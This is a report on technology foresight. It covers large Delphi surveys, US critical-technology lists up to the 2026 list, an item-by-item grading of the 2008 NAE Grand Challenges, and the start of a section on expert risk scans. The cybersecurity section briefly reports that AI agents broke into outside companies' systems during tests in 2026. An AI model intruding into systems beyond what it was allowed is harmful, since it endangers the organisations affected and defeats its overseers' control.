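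Accuracy seems to have had little to do with the decision to drop the survey. The complaints were about cost and usefulness, and many of the forecasts were not yet due. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the experts' estimates ten years later. From 2002 the government ran detailed studies of a few selected topics instead. Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008), in *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, reported that experienced observers much preferred these. About half of the people they surveyed agreed that the new model worked well and one in ten disagreed, though the programme had commissioned the review.

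### Why big surveys leave out the reasons

The British survey's faults were common. *A critical evaluation of 42, large-scale, science and technology foresight Delphi surveys* (Belton, Cuhls and Wright, 2022) examined national and other large surveys going back to the 1960s, with about 2,000 participants on average and up to about 450 items. The reviewers judged them against six steps for a sound Delphi survey from an earlier paper by Belton, MacDonald and colleagues, *Improving the practical application of the Delphi method in group-based judgment*. The steps cover tasks such as choosing respondents, keeping the number of questions manageable, writing the response scales and giving feedback between rounds.

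Most importantly, organisers seldom asked experts to explain their answers, and when they did, there were problems with how they summarised the explanations for the next round. Belton and colleagues also criticised the numerical feedback between rounds and the reporting of the final figures. As in Japan's surveys, dissenters therefore had little chance to argue their case, and respondents who were guessing had no good grounds for changing their answers.

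The size of the surveys explains much of this. A respondent who spent 30 seconds on each of 450 items would need almost four hours, and writing a two-minute explanation of each answer would take 15 more hours. If 2,000 people explained just 20 answers each, the organisers would have 40,000 comments to read and summarise before the next round. Gordon and Helmer could circulate dissenters' arguments in 1964 because their panels were small.

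Belton and colleagues suspect that the surveys are so big for political reasons, above all to show that a wide range of experts took part. They offer this as speculation, but it deserves some weight because one of them, Cuhls, spent years working on such surveys. It also fits the British case, where officials made the survey compulsory and the panels then hardly used it. If a government wants the research community to accept its priorities, 2,000 unexplained answers may help more than 50 well-argued ones, though it would probably learn more about the future from the 50.

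### Are specialists too optimistic?

One advantage of a large survey over a small committee of leading specialists is that it can include people with less at stake. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, compared respondents to a German Delphi survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998, and found that the higher they rated their own knowledge of a topic, the more optimistic they were. Among those with the highest self-ratings, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. They were especially hopeful that an innovation would come about, that it was truly new, and that it offered a chance of economic leadership.

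Tichy blames the experts' involvement in their fields, along with a tendency to underestimate how hard it is to make an invention work and get people to adopt it. Two details support him. The optimism was strongest for the least pioneering innovations and for organisational ones, where adoption is usually harder than invention and knowing the technology well doesn't help much with adoption. Knowledge alone also doesn't easily explain the gap between business and academic experts, since both groups had put themselves in the top category. Business people may have known more about markets, but companies also stand to gain when a government believes their technology is about to succeed.

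This can happen even when nobody is seeking money. People who think a technology has a great future are more likely to work on it. They may also believe what they would like to be true. The blog Hinesight describes research by Philipp Ecken, Tobias Gnatzy and Heiko von der Gracht on this desirability bias, which leads both experts and lay people to overestimate the chance of welcome events and underestimate the chance of unwelcome ones. If so, a specialist who overrates a technology's prospects might well underrate its dangers.

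Tichy shows that specialists are more optimistic than other people, but not that they are wrong, because the other people may be too pessimistic. In 2002 most of the German topics, which came from Japan's fifth survey, were not yet due. Few had fully come about by 2009, but many in the life sciences arrived early, and a more optimistic specialist would have been closer to the truth about those. Experts have also been too pessimistic about solar power. The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment's *National Objectives, Technology Criticality, and Technology Assessment* notes that its price in 2019 was already below what experts had forecast for 2030.

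Specialists also know things others don't, as Tetlock's results on nuclear proliferation suggest. Tichy partly agrees. He thinks self-rating is a reasonable way to find experts and recommends a panel with a fair mix of knowledge and employers rather than one without specialists.

Mixing specialists and outsiders helps only if their errors run in opposite directions. Suppose a technology arrives in 2010. If specialists predicted 2004 and outsiders predicted 2014, the average is 2009, which is closer than either forecast. If outsiders predicted 2008 instead, the average is 2006, which is less accurate than the outsiders' forecast alone. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so the two groups' answers are worth publishing separately.

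Checking forecasts against outcomes is more informative than comparing experts with each other. Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019), in *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, compared the forecasts from a medical device foresight exercise with what had happened five years later. They found false positives, where the experts had expected something that did not happen, and false negatives, where the experts had dismissed or missed something that did. Simply correcting for optimism would remove some of the false positives but make the false negatives worse.

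Apreda and colleagues think both kinds of error have the same cause. Experts start by discussing what a device has to do, then slip back into discussing the devices they know. For example, a panel on blood sugar monitoring that asks about a particular optical sensor may be too hopeful because its members have worked on that sensor, and may overlook a patch that does the same job in another way. If the panel keeps asking about the function, "continuous measurement without a finger prick", it has to consider both. Japan's ISDN forecast failed in much the same way. The medical device comparison covers one industry over five years, so it is weak evidence of how often experts make such mistakes elsewhere.

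### How an American list gets longer

The United States began making official lists before Britain launched its programme. In 1989 Congress ordered a panel of officials and private-sector members to name, every two years, up to 30 technologies "essential" for long-term national security or economic prosperity.

The third of these reports shows that limiting the number of technologies does little to force a choice. According to the White House's *Technology Selection and Analysis* (1995), a technology qualified if it met just one of several criteria, one of which was supporting goals the administration had already set out in a memorandum on research priorities. That is partly circular, because a government cannot use a list drawn from its existing priorities to check whether those priorities are right. All the relevant federal agencies could then comment on the draft, partly to "fill in gaps".

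For the fourth report, the White House changed its approach and had RAND interview managers from 39 firms. Popper (1998), in *Critical Technologies*, found that their answers depended on the role in which they spoke. As company managers, they named mostly software, microelectronics, telecommunications and sensors. When the interviewers asked the same managers to answer as technically literate members of the public, energy, the environment and the life sciences became much more prominent. The same panel could therefore produce two different lists, depending on whether its chair asked what mattered to the members' employers or to the country.

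Official lists became frequent again in the 2020s:

| List | Length |
|---|---|
| National critical technologies, under the 1989 law | At most 30 |
| White House, 2020 | 20 |
| White House, 2022 | 19 |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | At most 10, plus 5 national challenges |
| White House, 2024 | 18 |
| White House, 2026 | 14 |

The lists look shorter, but their entries have become broader. One of the ten "key technologies" in the CHIPS and Science Act, a law to support American research and chip-making, combines data storage, data management, distributed ledgers, cybersecurity and biometrics.

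The way agencies draw up the lists encourages this. According to the *Critical and Emerging Technology List Update* from OSTP, the White House science office, experts from 18 departments, agencies and offices spent a year identifying fields that their own organisations thought might be critical, and the 2022 list was the consensus they reached. Each agency gains if its own technologies go on the list and loses little if everyone else's do too, because the list has no fixed budget to divide. If each of the 18 proposed one technology and objected to none of the others, the list could reach 18 entries without anyone comparing them.

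The National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, a group of American researchers that ran a one-year pilot for the government, concluded that past lists often did little more than reflect stakeholder interests. It added that the country still had no working definition of "critical". The Network also compared three lists from 2022 and 2023 in a table of 18 rows, and 11 rows matched closely. This agreement is weak evidence that the entries are right, because the three lists share a focus on national security and the people who write them read each other's work.

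Lists by people with different interests agree less. *How Nations Prioritize Critical Technologies*, from the American think tank SCSP (Special Competitive Studies Project), draws on 112 lists that governments, companies and others around the world had published or updated since an earlier survey in 2022. Financial technology was among the top three subjects on lists from American investors and start-up accelerators, but none of the 14 US government lists mentioned it. Attention also followed the news, as it had in Japan's surveys. Explicit mentions of AI and related terms rose from 12% of the technologies on American lists in 2022 to 22% in 2024, after ChatGPT appeared.

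Nobody appears to have scored an American critical technology list against outcomes. The Network says this would be hard because results may take 10 to 30 years or more, far longer than any government lasts, and there is usually no way to know what would have happened otherwise. A more basic obstacle is that calling a technology "critical" is not a prediction. SSTI, an organisation that follows American science policy, reported in 1998 that the categories had not changed since 1991. Categories such as "software" and "materials" were so broad that it is hard to see how listing them could have proved wrong.

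Microelectronics has regularly appeared on US lists of critical technologies since 1991, yet the American share of the world's chip-making capacity fell from about 37% in 1990 to about 12% in 2020. The share might have fallen further without the lists, but being listed did not stop the decline. Congress did not approve large subsidies for chip factories until the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

### The official list in 2026

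The current American list is an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August. Its 14 areas are:

- advanced manufacturing and materials
- AI and autonomy
- biotechnology
- communications and networking
- directed energy, such as lasers
- future computing
- hypersonics and advanced missiles
- information management and cybersecurity
- nuclear energy
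- positioning, navigation and timing
- quantum information
- semiconductors and microelectronics
- sensing and signature management
- space

The list is shorter than in 2022 partly because it merges AI with autonomous systems, and manufacturing with materials. The 14 areas contain 87 subfields, from hardened operating systems for consumers to crewed spaceflight. The White House describes the list as narrower than an inventory of everything important to national security, and says that focused prioritisation makes the strategy affordable. But under the strategy, agencies are to prioritise 12 of the 14 areas for the battlefield, biotechnology for defending the homeland, and AI, biotechnology and quantum information as potentially transformative. Every area on the list is therefore a priority for at least one of these reasons.

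Some changes seem to reflect politics more than technology. The 2022 list had an area for renewable energy generation and storage, but the 2026 list, from a different administration, includes no energy technology except nuclear. Under AI, the new list includes "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security", both subjects of safety research. They are 2 of 12 AI subfields and the strategy does not rank them against the other 10, so their inclusion shows that officials consider them relevant, but not how much money they should get.

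The list does have practical uses. The American Institute of Physics reported that the previous version helped guide efforts to attract foreign specialists, including through easier visas. For research funding, agencies are to keep a dedicated focus on every area under the 2026 strategy, while a separate memorandum sets the research priorities for the 2028 budget.

The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* criticizes the strategy for never mentioning open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The White House says that the subfields it lists are only examples, and it still has to coordinate more detailed plans for the individual technologies. If agencies also treat the subfields as examples, the omission may not hurt open-weight developers. But British nanotechnology researchers lost out because officials treated a list of examples as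 a condition for funding.

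## 2008 to 2026: the fourteen Grand Challenges for Engineering, item by item

In February 2008 the US National Academy of Engineering, a body of elected leading engineers that advises the government, published its 14 Grand Challenges for Engineering. They have become one of the best-known challenge lists. Unlike Britain's foresight priorities, they came with no funding, so they could only work by persuading people.

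### Eighteen eminent people

The US National Science Foundation asked for the list. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *21 Century's Grand Engineering Challenges Unveiled* (2008), the Academy set up an 18-member committee in 2006 under former US defence secretary William Perry. For a year anyone could submit ideas through a website, and more than 50 specialists reviewed the committee's conclusions. The Academy's *2008 Annual Report* (2008) adds that the public could also rank the suggestions by priority.

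The committee decided not to rank its 14 challenges, and the Academy invited the public to vote on them after the announcement. Leaving the list unranked spared the members an argument, as it had for the British panels. But an agency with money for only three of the challenges could not use the list to decide which ones to fund.

Slides from the National Academy of Engineering show that at least 15 of the 18 members belonged to one of the national academies of engineering, science or medicine. They included Larry Page, a founder of Google; Craig Venter, who had raced the government to sequence the human genome; and Mario Molina, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer.

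Two members later gave accounts of the committee's work that seem to conflict, though both may be right. The National Academy of Engineering's *The Grand Challenges Revisited* covers a 2015 forum where seven of the 18 members looked back on that work. Calestous Juma, a specialist in international development, said that nobody had been "advocating his or her own area of interest", which was rare in his experience of committees. Alec Broers, a British engineer, said he had "argued strongly" for fusion, but this was not his own field, as he had made his name in microelectronics.

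Members did not need to plead for their own subjects, though, for those subjects to end up on the list. About half of the items match a member's existing work or public concerns:

| Member | Before the list | Item on the list |
|---|---|---|
| William Perry | Warned publicly about nuclear terrorism | Prevent nuclear terror |
| Ray Kurzweil | Wrote a book chapter in 2005 on reverse-engineering the brain | Reverse-engineer the brain |
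| Robert Langer | Invented new ways to deliver drugs | Engineer better medicines |
| Farouk El-Baz | Used radar images to find water under deserts | Provide access to clean water |
| Jaime Lerner | Redesigned the bus system of Curitiba, Brazil, as mayor | Restore and improve urban infrastructure |
| Robert Socolow | Helped run a Princeton programme on carbon emissions | Develop carbon sequestration methods |
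| Larry Page | Saw Google start a project in 2007 to make renewable power cheaper than coal | Make solar energy economical |

This need not mean that anyone behaved badly. The Academy presumably invited these people because they worked on large public problems, and an honest committee of 18 such people would tend to list the problems they knew. Membership also doesn't explain the whole list, since fusion and computer security were included even though the committee had no specialist in either. But Juma's remark is less reassuring than it sounds, because whoever chose the members had already determined much of the list.

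### No dates and no targets

None of the 14 items has a date or a measurable target. Several begin with verbs such as "advance", "enhance" and "improve", so any progress would satisfy them. The essays that accompany the list contain numbers, but these mostly describe conditions in 2008. The solar essay, for example, put the cost of solar electricity at 18 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, three to six times the going price. A reader can infer a target from that, but the committee did not set one.

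The deadline for the whole list was equally loose, and it moved later. Perry said in 2008 that the challenges could be met, "most of them early in this century". The Academy's annual report for that year gave "the next few decades". In 2015 the National Academy of Engineering's president, Dan Mote, gave the deadline as this century in a speech titled *NAE Strategic Plan Goals and Grand Challenges for Engineering*.

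Claims about the challenges' importance grew stronger as the deadline moved back. In 2008 the committee offered challenges that would improve how people live. In 2015 Mote described them as necessary "for continuation of life on the planet as we know it", and the preface to Olson's *Grand Challenges for Engineering* (2016) makes much the same claim. That description may fit managing carbon, but it is a strange one for enhancing virtual reality. The National Academy of Engineering's 2017 booklet, *NAE Grand Challenges for Engineering*, kept all 14 items unchanged.

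### How the 14 items stand in late 2026

The verdicts below are this report's own, and a reasonable grader could dispute several. An item whose goal is a technology counts as met if the technology is in wide use, and as partly met if people use it regularly but it falls well short of what the committee described. An item whose goal is better conditions, such as clean water for everyone, counts as met if the problem is largely gone, and as partly met if it has eased since 2008.

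Most of the indicators come from organisations that regularly publish statistics: the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), the International Energy Agency (IEA), the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Health Organization (WHO) with UNICEF, the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), the US government's health technology office (ONC), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the FBI and the Pew Research Center. The others come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the FlyWire consortium of brain researchers, the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), the technology news site The Verge and, for fusion, World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

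| Challenge | What the 2008 text asked for | Indicator | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make solar energy economical | Solar electricity that competes on price | New large plants averaged 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, against 41.7 in 2010 (IRENA, 2025) | Met |
| Provide energy from fusion | Fusion power on a commercial scale | ITER, the main international experiment, plans deuterium fusion for 2035 (World Nuclear News, October 2026) | Not met |
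| Develop carbon sequestration methods | Ways to capture carbon dioxide and store it safely | Capacity of about 50 million tonnes a year, under 0.2% of emissions (IEA, 2025) | Partly met |
| Manage the nitrogen cycle | Less waste of fertiliser and more recycling | Farmers used about 108 million tonnes of nitrogen fertiliser in 2022, a third more than in 2000 (FAO, 2024) | Not met |
| Provide access to clean water | Affordable clean water for those without it | 74% of people had safely managed drinking water in 2024, up from 68% in 2015 (WHO and UNICEF, 2025) | Partly met |
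| Restore and improve urban infrastructure | Better transport, power, water and waste systems | US infrastructure earned a C, up from a D in 2009 (ASCE, 2025) | Partly met |
| Advance health informatics | Linked medical records and a faster response to outbreaks | 96% of US hospitals had certified electronic records in 2021; about 9% had even a basic system in 2008 (ONC) | Partly met |
| Engineer better medicines | Treatment suited to a patient's genes, better drugs and vaccines | The FDA approved the first treatment based on CRISPR gene editing (December 2023) | Partly met |
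| Reverse-engineer the brain | Enough understanding to treat the brain and to build thinking machines | A full wiring map of a fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons (FlyWire, October 2024) | Not met |
| Prevent nuclear terror | Secure nuclear material, and ways to detect and respond to an attack | 22 countries held weapons-usable material, down from 32 in 2012 (NTI, 2023) | Partly met |
| Secure cyberspace | Protection for banks, infrastructure and national security | Reported losses from internet crime reached $16.6 billion in 2024, against $265 million in 2008 (FBI, 2025) | Not met |
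| Enhance virtual reality | A convincing illusion of being elsewhere, for training, treatment and communication | Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets (The Verge, 2023) | Partly met |
| Advance personalised learning | Teaching that adapts to each student | 26% of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork (Pew, January 2025) | Partly met |
| Engineer the tools of scientific discovery | New instruments and methods for science | A free database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures (EMBL-EBI, 2022) | Met |

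Two of the 14 challenges have been met, eight partly met and four not met. The realisation rate is therefore 14% under the strict rule and 71% under the lenient one, or 43% if each partial success counts as half. The lenient rate is almost the same as the 70% for Japan's surveys, but it depends even more on partial successes.

One of the two full successes, engineering the tools of scientific discovery, could hardly have failed, because scientists always build new tools. Since 2008 these have included gravitational-wave detectors, the Webb telescope and AI systems that prove long-open mathematical theorems. Without that challenge, solar power is the only clear success. A more generous grader might argue that virtual reality and medicines only had to improve, which they plainly have, and so raise the count from a strict 2 out of 14 to 4 out of 14, or 29%. The total depends more on how the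 committee worded the challenges than on the evidence.

Some of the indicators should also be read with caution. American civil engineers benefit from infrastructure spending, so they have a reason to grade the country's infrastructure harshly. Electronic medical records spread mainly because a 2009 law paid hospitals and doctors to adopt them, and some American health departments still received test results by fax during the 2020 pandemic.

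No terrorist has set off a nuclear bomb, but none had before 2008 either, so a forecast of "no change" would have been correct. The New York Times reported in 2004 that Perry thought there was an even chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within the decade. The Brier penalty for his estimate is 0.25, though he spent those years trying to prevent such an attack.

### Solar power

The committee was right that engineers could make solar energy cheap. The 2008 essay asked for solar power that could compete with fossil fuels, and in most sunny countries it now does. IRENA found that electricity from new large solar plants cost an average of 4.3 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024, about 40% less than the cheapest new fossil-fuel alternative. That figure leaves out the cost of the batteries or other backup needed to supply power at night.

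When the challenges were announced, Kurzweil made a much bolder forecast than the committee's. He told reporters that solar energy was doubling every two years, so it would grow about 1,000-fold in 20 years and meet all the world's energy needs. His growth rate has been almost exactly right. Solar plants generated about 12 terawatt-hours in 2008 and about 2,100 in 2024, a doubling every 2.1 years. His conclusion was wrong because he misjudged the starting point. A thousand times the 2008 output is 12,000 terawatt-hours, about 60% of the electricity the world used that year and less than a tenth of its total energy. In 2024, solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity.

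The fall in price probably owes very little to the list. Germany had guaranteed owners of solar panels high prices for their electricity since 2000, and the resulting demand encouraged Chinese manufacturers to build huge factories. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies to expand the market accounted for around 60% of the fall in the cost of solar panels between 1980 and 2012. Prices had been dropping for three decades before the committee met, and extending that trend would have predicted much of the later fall.

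In 2011, the US Department of Energy launched a programme called SunShot, which aimed for large solar plants to produce electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020. They reached that price in 2017. Unlike the Academy's item, SunShot had a numerical target, a deadline and a budget. But it probably doesn't deserve most of the credit either, because the world price of panels depended mainly on what happened in Germany and China.

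### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as happens in the sun. ITER, a reactor that 35 countries are building in the south of France, is the biggest attempt to show that fusion could supply power on earth. It is meant to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating, although the whole plant may need another 300 megawatts of electricity. ITER will not generate any electricity.

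World Nuclear News reports that construction of the ITER fusion reactor began in 2010, with first plasma, the first test of the machine with hot gas, planned for 2018. In 2016 ITER's council moved that date to 2025. Fusion between deuterium nuclei is now planned for 2035, and the reaction with tritium that would produce serious power is planned for several years later. The equivalent of the first milestone is now nine years away, compared with eight when construction began. The two milestones differ, so the delay is not simply 17 years. Japanese experts' dates for stopping the spread of cancer receded in the same way.

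Construction, at least, is going better. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that ITER installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules in July, almost six months early. The seventh followed in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two are due by about mid-2027.

Broers told the 2015 forum that ITER would produce net power by the late 2020s. He said a British start-up, Tokamak Energy, hoped to do so within five or ten years, and that experts thought this overoptimistic, "but who knows?" The experts were right. In August 2026, Shankland (2026) wrote in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post for a rival company, that only one machine had ever achieved net fusion energy. That machine is the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, which in December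 2022 put 2.05 megajoules of laser light into a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules out, though the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

Investors are more hopeful about fusion than they were in 2008. Nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026) reports that fusion start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, but that no experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes. Fusion is one of the easiest of the 14 items to grade, because the test is whether a fusion power station supplies the grid.

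### Carbon capture

Taken literally, the carbon item asked for methods of sequestration, which already existed when the committee wrote it. A Norwegian gas field had been pumping about a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year into rock under the North Sea since 1996. The committee wanted such methods used on a scale that would slow global warming, and this has barely begun. Carbon capture plants worldwide can capture about 50 million tonnes a year, while burning fossil fuels releases more than 37 billion. Oil companies use much of the captured gas to push more oil out of old wells.

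In 2009 the International Energy Agency published a roadmap that called for 100 large projects by 2020, storing about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2020 the world had around 20 projects, with a capacity of about 40 million tonnes a year. The roadmap's target was clearly missed, whereas "develop carbon sequestration methods" can be counted as partly met indefinitely because it specifies no amount.

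The contrast with solar power has more to do with economics than engineering. A solar panel produces something people want to buy, and factories make panels by the million, so each generation can be slightly cheaper than the last. A capture plant is a large one-off construction project that adds to the cost of the facility it is attached to, and its owner earns nothing from it unless the government taxes emissions or pays for storage. Progress on the challenge the committee had set for engineers therefore depended mainly on government policy.

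### Reverse-engineering the brain

The item on the brain won the most enthusiastic early support, at least from people who worked on the subject. Roysam, Shain and Ascoli (2009), in *The Central Role of Neuroinformatics*, called it the Academy's "grandest challenge" and thought the list had prepared the way for the next major research programmes. The three specialised in software for analysing brain data, so they stood to gain if they were right.

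Two large brain research programmes began in 2013, but both have other origins. The US BRAIN Initiative developed from a proposal that neuroscientists and nanoscientists drew up after a 2011 meeting. The European Union's Human Brain Project grew out of work that the neuroscientist Henry Markram started in Switzerland in 2005, three years before the Academy's list.

Markram had said in 2009 that a detailed computer model of a human brain was possible within ten years. The EU chose his project as one of two research "flagships", each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade. Many neuroscientists thought the goal premature because nobody knew enough about how neurons work together to say what a simulation should contain. In 2014, after the project's leaders cut cognition research from its core, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter of protest, and hundreds more soon joined.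 A mediation committee agreed with many of the criticisms. New managers took over, and the project turned from simulating a brain to building maps, databases and computing services for other researchers.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a set of shared software tools called EBRAINS and several thousand papers. It failed to simulate a human brain, which was the goal that had won it the money. Scientists who use the tools value them, and a grader who looked only at the revised goals would call the project a reasonable success.

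When FlyWire published its work in 2024, the best map of a whole adult brain was of a fruit fly brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many. A map is also only a start. Biologists have had the wiring diagram of a small worm with 302 neurons since 1986 and still can't fully predict its behaviour. Implants that turn brain signals into speech have helped a few paralysed people in trials, which is progress towards the medical half of the goal, but not enough for the item to count as partly met.

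### Cybersecurity

The committee diagnosed this problem better than most. It argued in its essay that firewalls around a network do not work, because an attacker who gets past them can move around freely. In 2022 the White House ordered federal agencies to stop relying on that approach and to check every user and device individually.

Engineers have also improved many of the tools. Most web traffic was unencrypted in 2008, and nearly all is now encrypted. Google reported in 2024 that errors in handling memory, long the main source of serious security flaws, had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in five years, largely because programmers had switched to safer languages.

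Losses grew anyway. Those reported to the FBI were more than 60 times higher in 2024 than in 2008, while prices rose by only about half. People may report more of their losses than they used to, and far more money now moves online, so the risk per transaction has grown less than the total. But the committee wanted critical systems to be safe, and criminals have since shut down many hospitals and, in 2021, a major American fuel pipeline. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. Unlike fusion, security has opponents who adapt to every improvement, so a committee can list it as a priority in any decade with little risk of being wrong.

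### Personalised learning

Software that adapts to each student made slow progress for most of the period since 2008. Then ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and within two years a quarter of American teenagers had used it for schoolwork. A chatbot can explain a point in several ways at any hour, which is close to what the committee had in mind.

It is less clear whether students learn more. In an experiment at Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that physics students learned about twice as much with a carefully designed AI tutor as in a well-taught class, and in less time. But in a study of nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than other pupils on the practice problems, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A version that gave hints instead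 of answers did little or no harm to exam marks, but did not raise them either.

American 13- and 14-year-olds had lower average scores on national reading and mathematics tests in 2024 than in 2007. The pandemic explains part of the decline, but scores had begun falling before it.

In its 2008 text, the committee wanted teaching to suit each student's "learning style", such as a preference for pictures over words. In a review published at the end of that year, Harold Pashler and three other psychologists found almost no good evidence that matching lessons to styles helps anyone learn. The committee had no specialist in the psychology of learning, who might have warned it that the idea was already in doubt.

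### Where AI and pandemics went

Neither artificial intelligence nor pandemics has its own item, but both appear in the text. Vague wording is again a problem, because a sympathetic grader could say that the committee foresaw both.

The committee discussed AI in its essay on the brain. It wrote that computers had mastered narrow skills such as chess but that general intelligence had remained elusive, perhaps partly because designers had paid too little attention to real brains. It advised learning how the brain works and then building machines on the same principles.

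AI instead advanced without anyone having worked out how the brain thinks, and it has since helped researchers study the brain. The neural networks behind today's AI borrow a few old ideas from biology, and one successful design drew on studies of how cats see. But the systems that became generally capable after 2020 did so mainly because companies trained them on far more text with far more computing power. FlyWire's researchers later needed neural networks to trace the fly's neurons through millions of microscope images, which would have taken people working by hand many decades.

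The committee missed AI despite having members with relevant expertise. Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI by 2029, Page ran a company that depended on machine learning, and Danny Hillis had founded a firm in the 1980s to build computers for AI. The problem was that the committee presented AI as a benefit of understanding the brain, which gave readers no reason to prepare for AI that arrived before that understanding did. It also discussed what intelligent machines could do for people, but not how people would keep them under control.

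The committee discussed pandemics under health informatics, where it wrote that stronger information systems were essential to counter them, along with biological and chemical attacks. It mentioned vaccines under better medicines. So the list included some of what the world needed in 2020, when companies designed vaccines within days of reading the new coronavirus's genetic code. But it treated pandemics as a reason for better medical records rather than as a priority of their own.

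The list devoted an item to nuclear terrorism but none to pandemics. Nuclear terrorism has killed nobody, while the WHO estimates that the Covid-19 pandemic led to almost 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Judging the choice by the outcome alone would be unfair, since a nuclear bomb in a large city could also have killed enormous numbers of people. But the committee could have known about the danger of a pandemic, because President George W. Bush had asked Congress in 2005 for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic flu. The committee was led by a former defence secretary and had no specialist in infectious disease, which perhaps made it more likely to give nuclear terrorism its own item.

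At the 2015 forum, someone asked what the fifteenth challenge should be. The National Academy of Engineering's *Grand Challenges for Engineering* reports that participants had noticed the list left out food production and population growth. El-Baz replied that the water challenge implied food, and Broers said the nitrogen challenge did. If readers interpret the challenges this broadly, a list of 14 can cover almost anything. For the fifteenth, the inventor Dean Kamen proposed an environment in which people communicate and cooperate better, and Broers suggested giving all women the knowledge and means to decide how many children to have. Nobody in that exchange named AI or a pandemic. Five months later, a computer beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and Covid-19 followed little more than four years after the forum.

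### What the list changed

The question in the forum's preface was whether there had been progress on solving the challenges, but the seven members mostly talked about other things. They were surprised by how readily other people had taken up the idea. Socolow said he had had no idea of "the leverage it would have", and much of the discussion was about how to interest schoolchildren in engineering. Several members described progress in their own work, including El-Baz on finding groundwater and Jackie Ying on an insulin that responds to blood sugar, but nobody went through the 14 items to ask which were on course.

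Their surprise was reasonable. Mote recalled that the National Science Foundation paid for the study but not for any follow-up, and that the committee offered no plan for acting on the list. Most of what followed was in education. In 2010 the engineering deans of Duke University and the University of Southern California and the president of Olin College proposed a Grand Challenge Scholars Program, which prepares students for careers working on such problems through research, courses outside engineering and community work.

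In 2015, 122 American engineering schools told the White House that they would each aim to produce at least 20 such graduates a year. If all of them succeeded, they would produce about 24,000 in a decade, or roughly 2% of the country's engineering graduates. These students had already chosen engineering, and nobody seems to have measured how far the programme changed their careers. A study could, for example, follow applicants to an oversubscribed programme and compare those who got in with those who just missed.

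The American, British and Chinese academies of engineering also held joint summits in London in 2013, Beijing in 2015 and Washington in 2017. The Beijing summit drew more than 800 people and included a contest for student business plans. Kamen's robotics competitions for schools also took up the challenges, and the first event of his new international contest, in 2017, was about clean water. These events may have started some useful projects, and cooperation between American and Chinese engineers has some value in itself. But attendance figures are weak evidence of influence on the 14 problems, just as participants' praise was weak evidence of the British foresight programme's influence.

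The list may also have had influence through the members of its committee. In December 2008 President-elect Barack Obama chose one of them, the marine scientist Jane Lubchenco, to run the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. But she was already one of the country's leading environmental scientists, and was probably invited onto the committee for the same reasons Obama picked her.

The project page, also called *NAE Grand Challenges for Engineering*, now lists the programme as completed, with a date of 19 September 2025, but this refers to the Academy's project, not the challenges themselves. Most of the effort on solar power, fusion and brain research since 2008 came from governments and companies with their own reasons for pursuing it. The list's clearest effect was on how engineering schools described their subject to students. That is worth something, but it was not what the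 National Science Foundation had asked the committee to work out.

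## 2009 to 2023: expert lists of dangers and what happened next

Of the 14 engineering challenges, preventing nuclear terrorism was hard to grade because successful prevention is difficult to tell apart from there never having been much danger. The same problem affects nearly every item on a list of only dangers.

The rarity of disasters is one reason it is hard to tell which expert judged a danger better. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a certain disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. The chance of ten years without one is 90% by the first estimate and 74% by the second, so a decade without the disaster favours the first estimate by only about 1.2 to 1. It would take about 113 years without the disaster to favour it by 10 to 1.

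Successful prevention also removes the evidence that a warning was right, as may have happened with the year 2000 computer bug. People who write warnings are rarely penalised for false alarms, but an official who leaves a danger off a list may have to explain the omission to an inquiry, so officials have a reason to make their lists long. Britain's National Risk Register of 2023 has 89 entries. If every danger has a 10% chance of striking within a decade, a panel that lists 10 can expect one to strike and a panel that lists 90 can expect nine. The second panel will look more far-sighted, although its list gives the government less help in deciding where to spend money.

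### The first conservation horizon scan

In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to promote biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed how these policies might harm the environment, and learned about the effects much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019), in *Conservation issues on the horizon*, describe this oversight as the surprise that led to their annual horizon scans. Bill Sutherland, a zoologist at Cambridge, thought conservationists could have anticipated biofuels if they had been looking.

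Sutherland, Clout and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2010*, explain how the 23 members of the first panel chose 15 issues in 2009:

- Each member put forward between one and four issues, alone or after asking colleagues, which made 61 in all.
- Everyone scored each issue from 1 to 10 and noted whether they had heard of it. High scores were for issues that were both poorly known and potentially important. This gave a shortlist of 35, and members rescued six more.
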